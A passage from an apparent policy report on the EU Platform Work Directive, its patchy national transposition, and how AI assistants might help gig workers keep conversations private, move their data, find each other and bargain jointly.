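The guidelines also allow workers to coordinate beforehand if they need to do so to negotiate an agreement. Couriers whose assistants compared offers and settled on a joint demand to Deliveroo would probably be covered. A standing rule to decline low-paying orders when no negotiation is expected fits the guidelines less well. The guidelines don't give couriers a right to make Deliveroo negotiate, and they don't bind the courts.

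### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, sets minimum rules that each member state must write into its own law. When the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Some of the rules on software also apply to workers who are not employees.

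| Article | What it requires | Does it cover the genuinely self-employed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Platforms may not use automated systems to process private conversations, predict collective action or infer union membership | Yes |
| 9 | Platforms must explain the main factors in automated decisions, and transfer a worker's data to a third party on request | Yes |
| 10 | A human being must make any decision to suspend or close an account | Yes |
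| 13 | Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such systems | No |
| 20 | Platforms must give workers a private way to contact each other and their representatives, and may not monitor it | Yes |

Uber drivers suspect that their pay depends on who they are. Article 9 requires platforms to describe how a worker's own data or behaviour affects automated decisions, including those that set the price of each job. British drivers won't benefit, because the UK has left the EU.

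Article 7 would restrict some uses of a platform's own assistant. If a courier asked the assistant whether to join a strike, the platform could not use the question to predict who would strike or to work out who belonged to a union. It is less clear whether the platform could keep and read the conversation. The article protects "private conversations", but the platform could argue that a courier who writes to its assistant is writing to the company.

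Companies that break the rules on data and automated decisions can be fined as much as under the EU's general data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Regulators have already used that law against platforms. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

### Four countries out of 27

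The deadline for putting the directive into national law was December 2, 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch counted three countries that had done so by the day before: Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, adds Lithuania, citing a tally by the news site EUobserver. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had carried out parts of the directive.

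Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Germany's upper house of parliament had asked the government for a bill in time for the deadline. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the upper house also suggested requiring platforms to employ food couriers directly. Without that requirement, a courier may win employee status but end up working for a small subcontractor, while the platform's software still assigns the orders.

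The delay matters because a directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until a country has written it into law. A courier in Berlin therefore can't yet go to court to demand the private channel that Article 20 requires. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, and last year it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers, but such cases take years. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions also fear some countries will use implementation to weaken their existing labor laws, although the directive forbids using it as grounds for reducing protection.

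### Keeping conversations from the employer

A law modelled on Article 20 could require employers that supply an assistant to let workers ask it about pay, conditions and unions in a space the employer can't read. But employers sometimes have good reasons to read what workers write there, such as investigating a harassment complaint or a leak of patients' records. Some employers would probably respond to such a law by blocking these subjects or withdrawing the assistant.

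A membership organization can promise confidentiality more credibly, but deleting records to protect members can leave them without evidence. The domestic workers' alliance deletes conversations after seven days, so a cleaner who needs to prove in August what she reported in May must have kept her own copy. A court can also stop a service from deleting conversations. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.

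Reporting only totals protects individuals but can also hide small groups. If a union's dashboard shows a complaint only after 20 workers have made it, a complaint specific to a night shift of 15 will never appear, even if all 15 make it.

### Moving the records

Under Article 9, a platform worker can tell the platform to send their work data directly to someone else, such as a union or an assistant. But the right covers only data generated by the worker's own work, and using it must not harm customers' data rights, so a platform might leave out a passenger's fare.

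Incompatible formats are less of an obstacle than they used to be. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that AI agents can cheaply connect services that were not designed to work together. It also warns of security holes, unauthorized access to data, accidental breaches of terms of service and new dependence on the companies that make the agents. A driver whose agent accidentally breaches the platform's terms could lose their account.

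Making data easy to transfer also helps thieves. A fake "pay checker" could collect the movements of thousands of drivers, including where they start and finish each day. Certifying the services that may receive the data would reduce that danger, but it would also favour established organizations over small new ones, such as a group set up by six couriers.

### Letting workers find each other

The EU Platform Work Directive requires platforms to provide a channel for workers to communicate with each other, but doesn't say how good it must be. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing Article 20 of the EU Platform Work Directive*, which draws on workshops with experts, points out that a platform could technically comply with a channel that is slow, badly publicized and unpleasant to use. The paper considers four possible operators for the channel.

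Having a protected team inside the company run the channel would be practical, but the team would still be company staff, so this might break the ban on monitoring. An outside firm would give platforms more legal certainty but cost more. Unions could run the channel, and several platform operators said they were open to that, though rival unions may compete for the same workers. A nonprofit funded by both unions and platforms would share the cost and reduce the conflict of interest.

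Whoever runs the channel has to keep out spam, fraud and abuse without letting the platform read the messages. Moderators would also have to decide whether a post about better pay at another platform is useful information or advertising. They would need to check that members are workers, or a manager could join under a courier's name.

If an assistant offered to introduce 40 couriers with the same complaint to each other and only 12 agreed, it could put those 12 in one group and keep the other 28 anonymous. That protects the 28, but the 12 may underestimate how many couriers share their complaint unless the assistant also tells them the total.

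### A safe harbor for joint bargaining

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects people from liability if they stay within stated limits. A safe harbor for contractors could allow their assistants to share offers, agree on a minimum and refuse anything lower when negotiating with a company that buys the contractors' labor. It could borrow the size test in the EU guidelines, so that couriers could bargain collectively with Deliveroo but not with a family restaurant. It would not cover prices charged to the public, because dentists' assistants could otherwise use it to fix what patients pay.

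Customers would still bear part of the cost. If drivers won £2 more for a £20 trip and the company passed on half, passengers would pay 5% more. Some would travel less, leaving fewer trips for the drivers. Companies would also ask for the same freedom for their own agents. A badly written law might let rival platforms share their pay offers, which would leave workers worse off than before.

The law would also have to settle how firmly a worker can commit to the bloc. American unions may fine members who cross a picket line, but not those who resign from the union before crossing. A similar rule for assistants would let a driver leave the bloc and recover the deposit before accepting a side deal. The deposit would then do little to keep drivers in the bloc.
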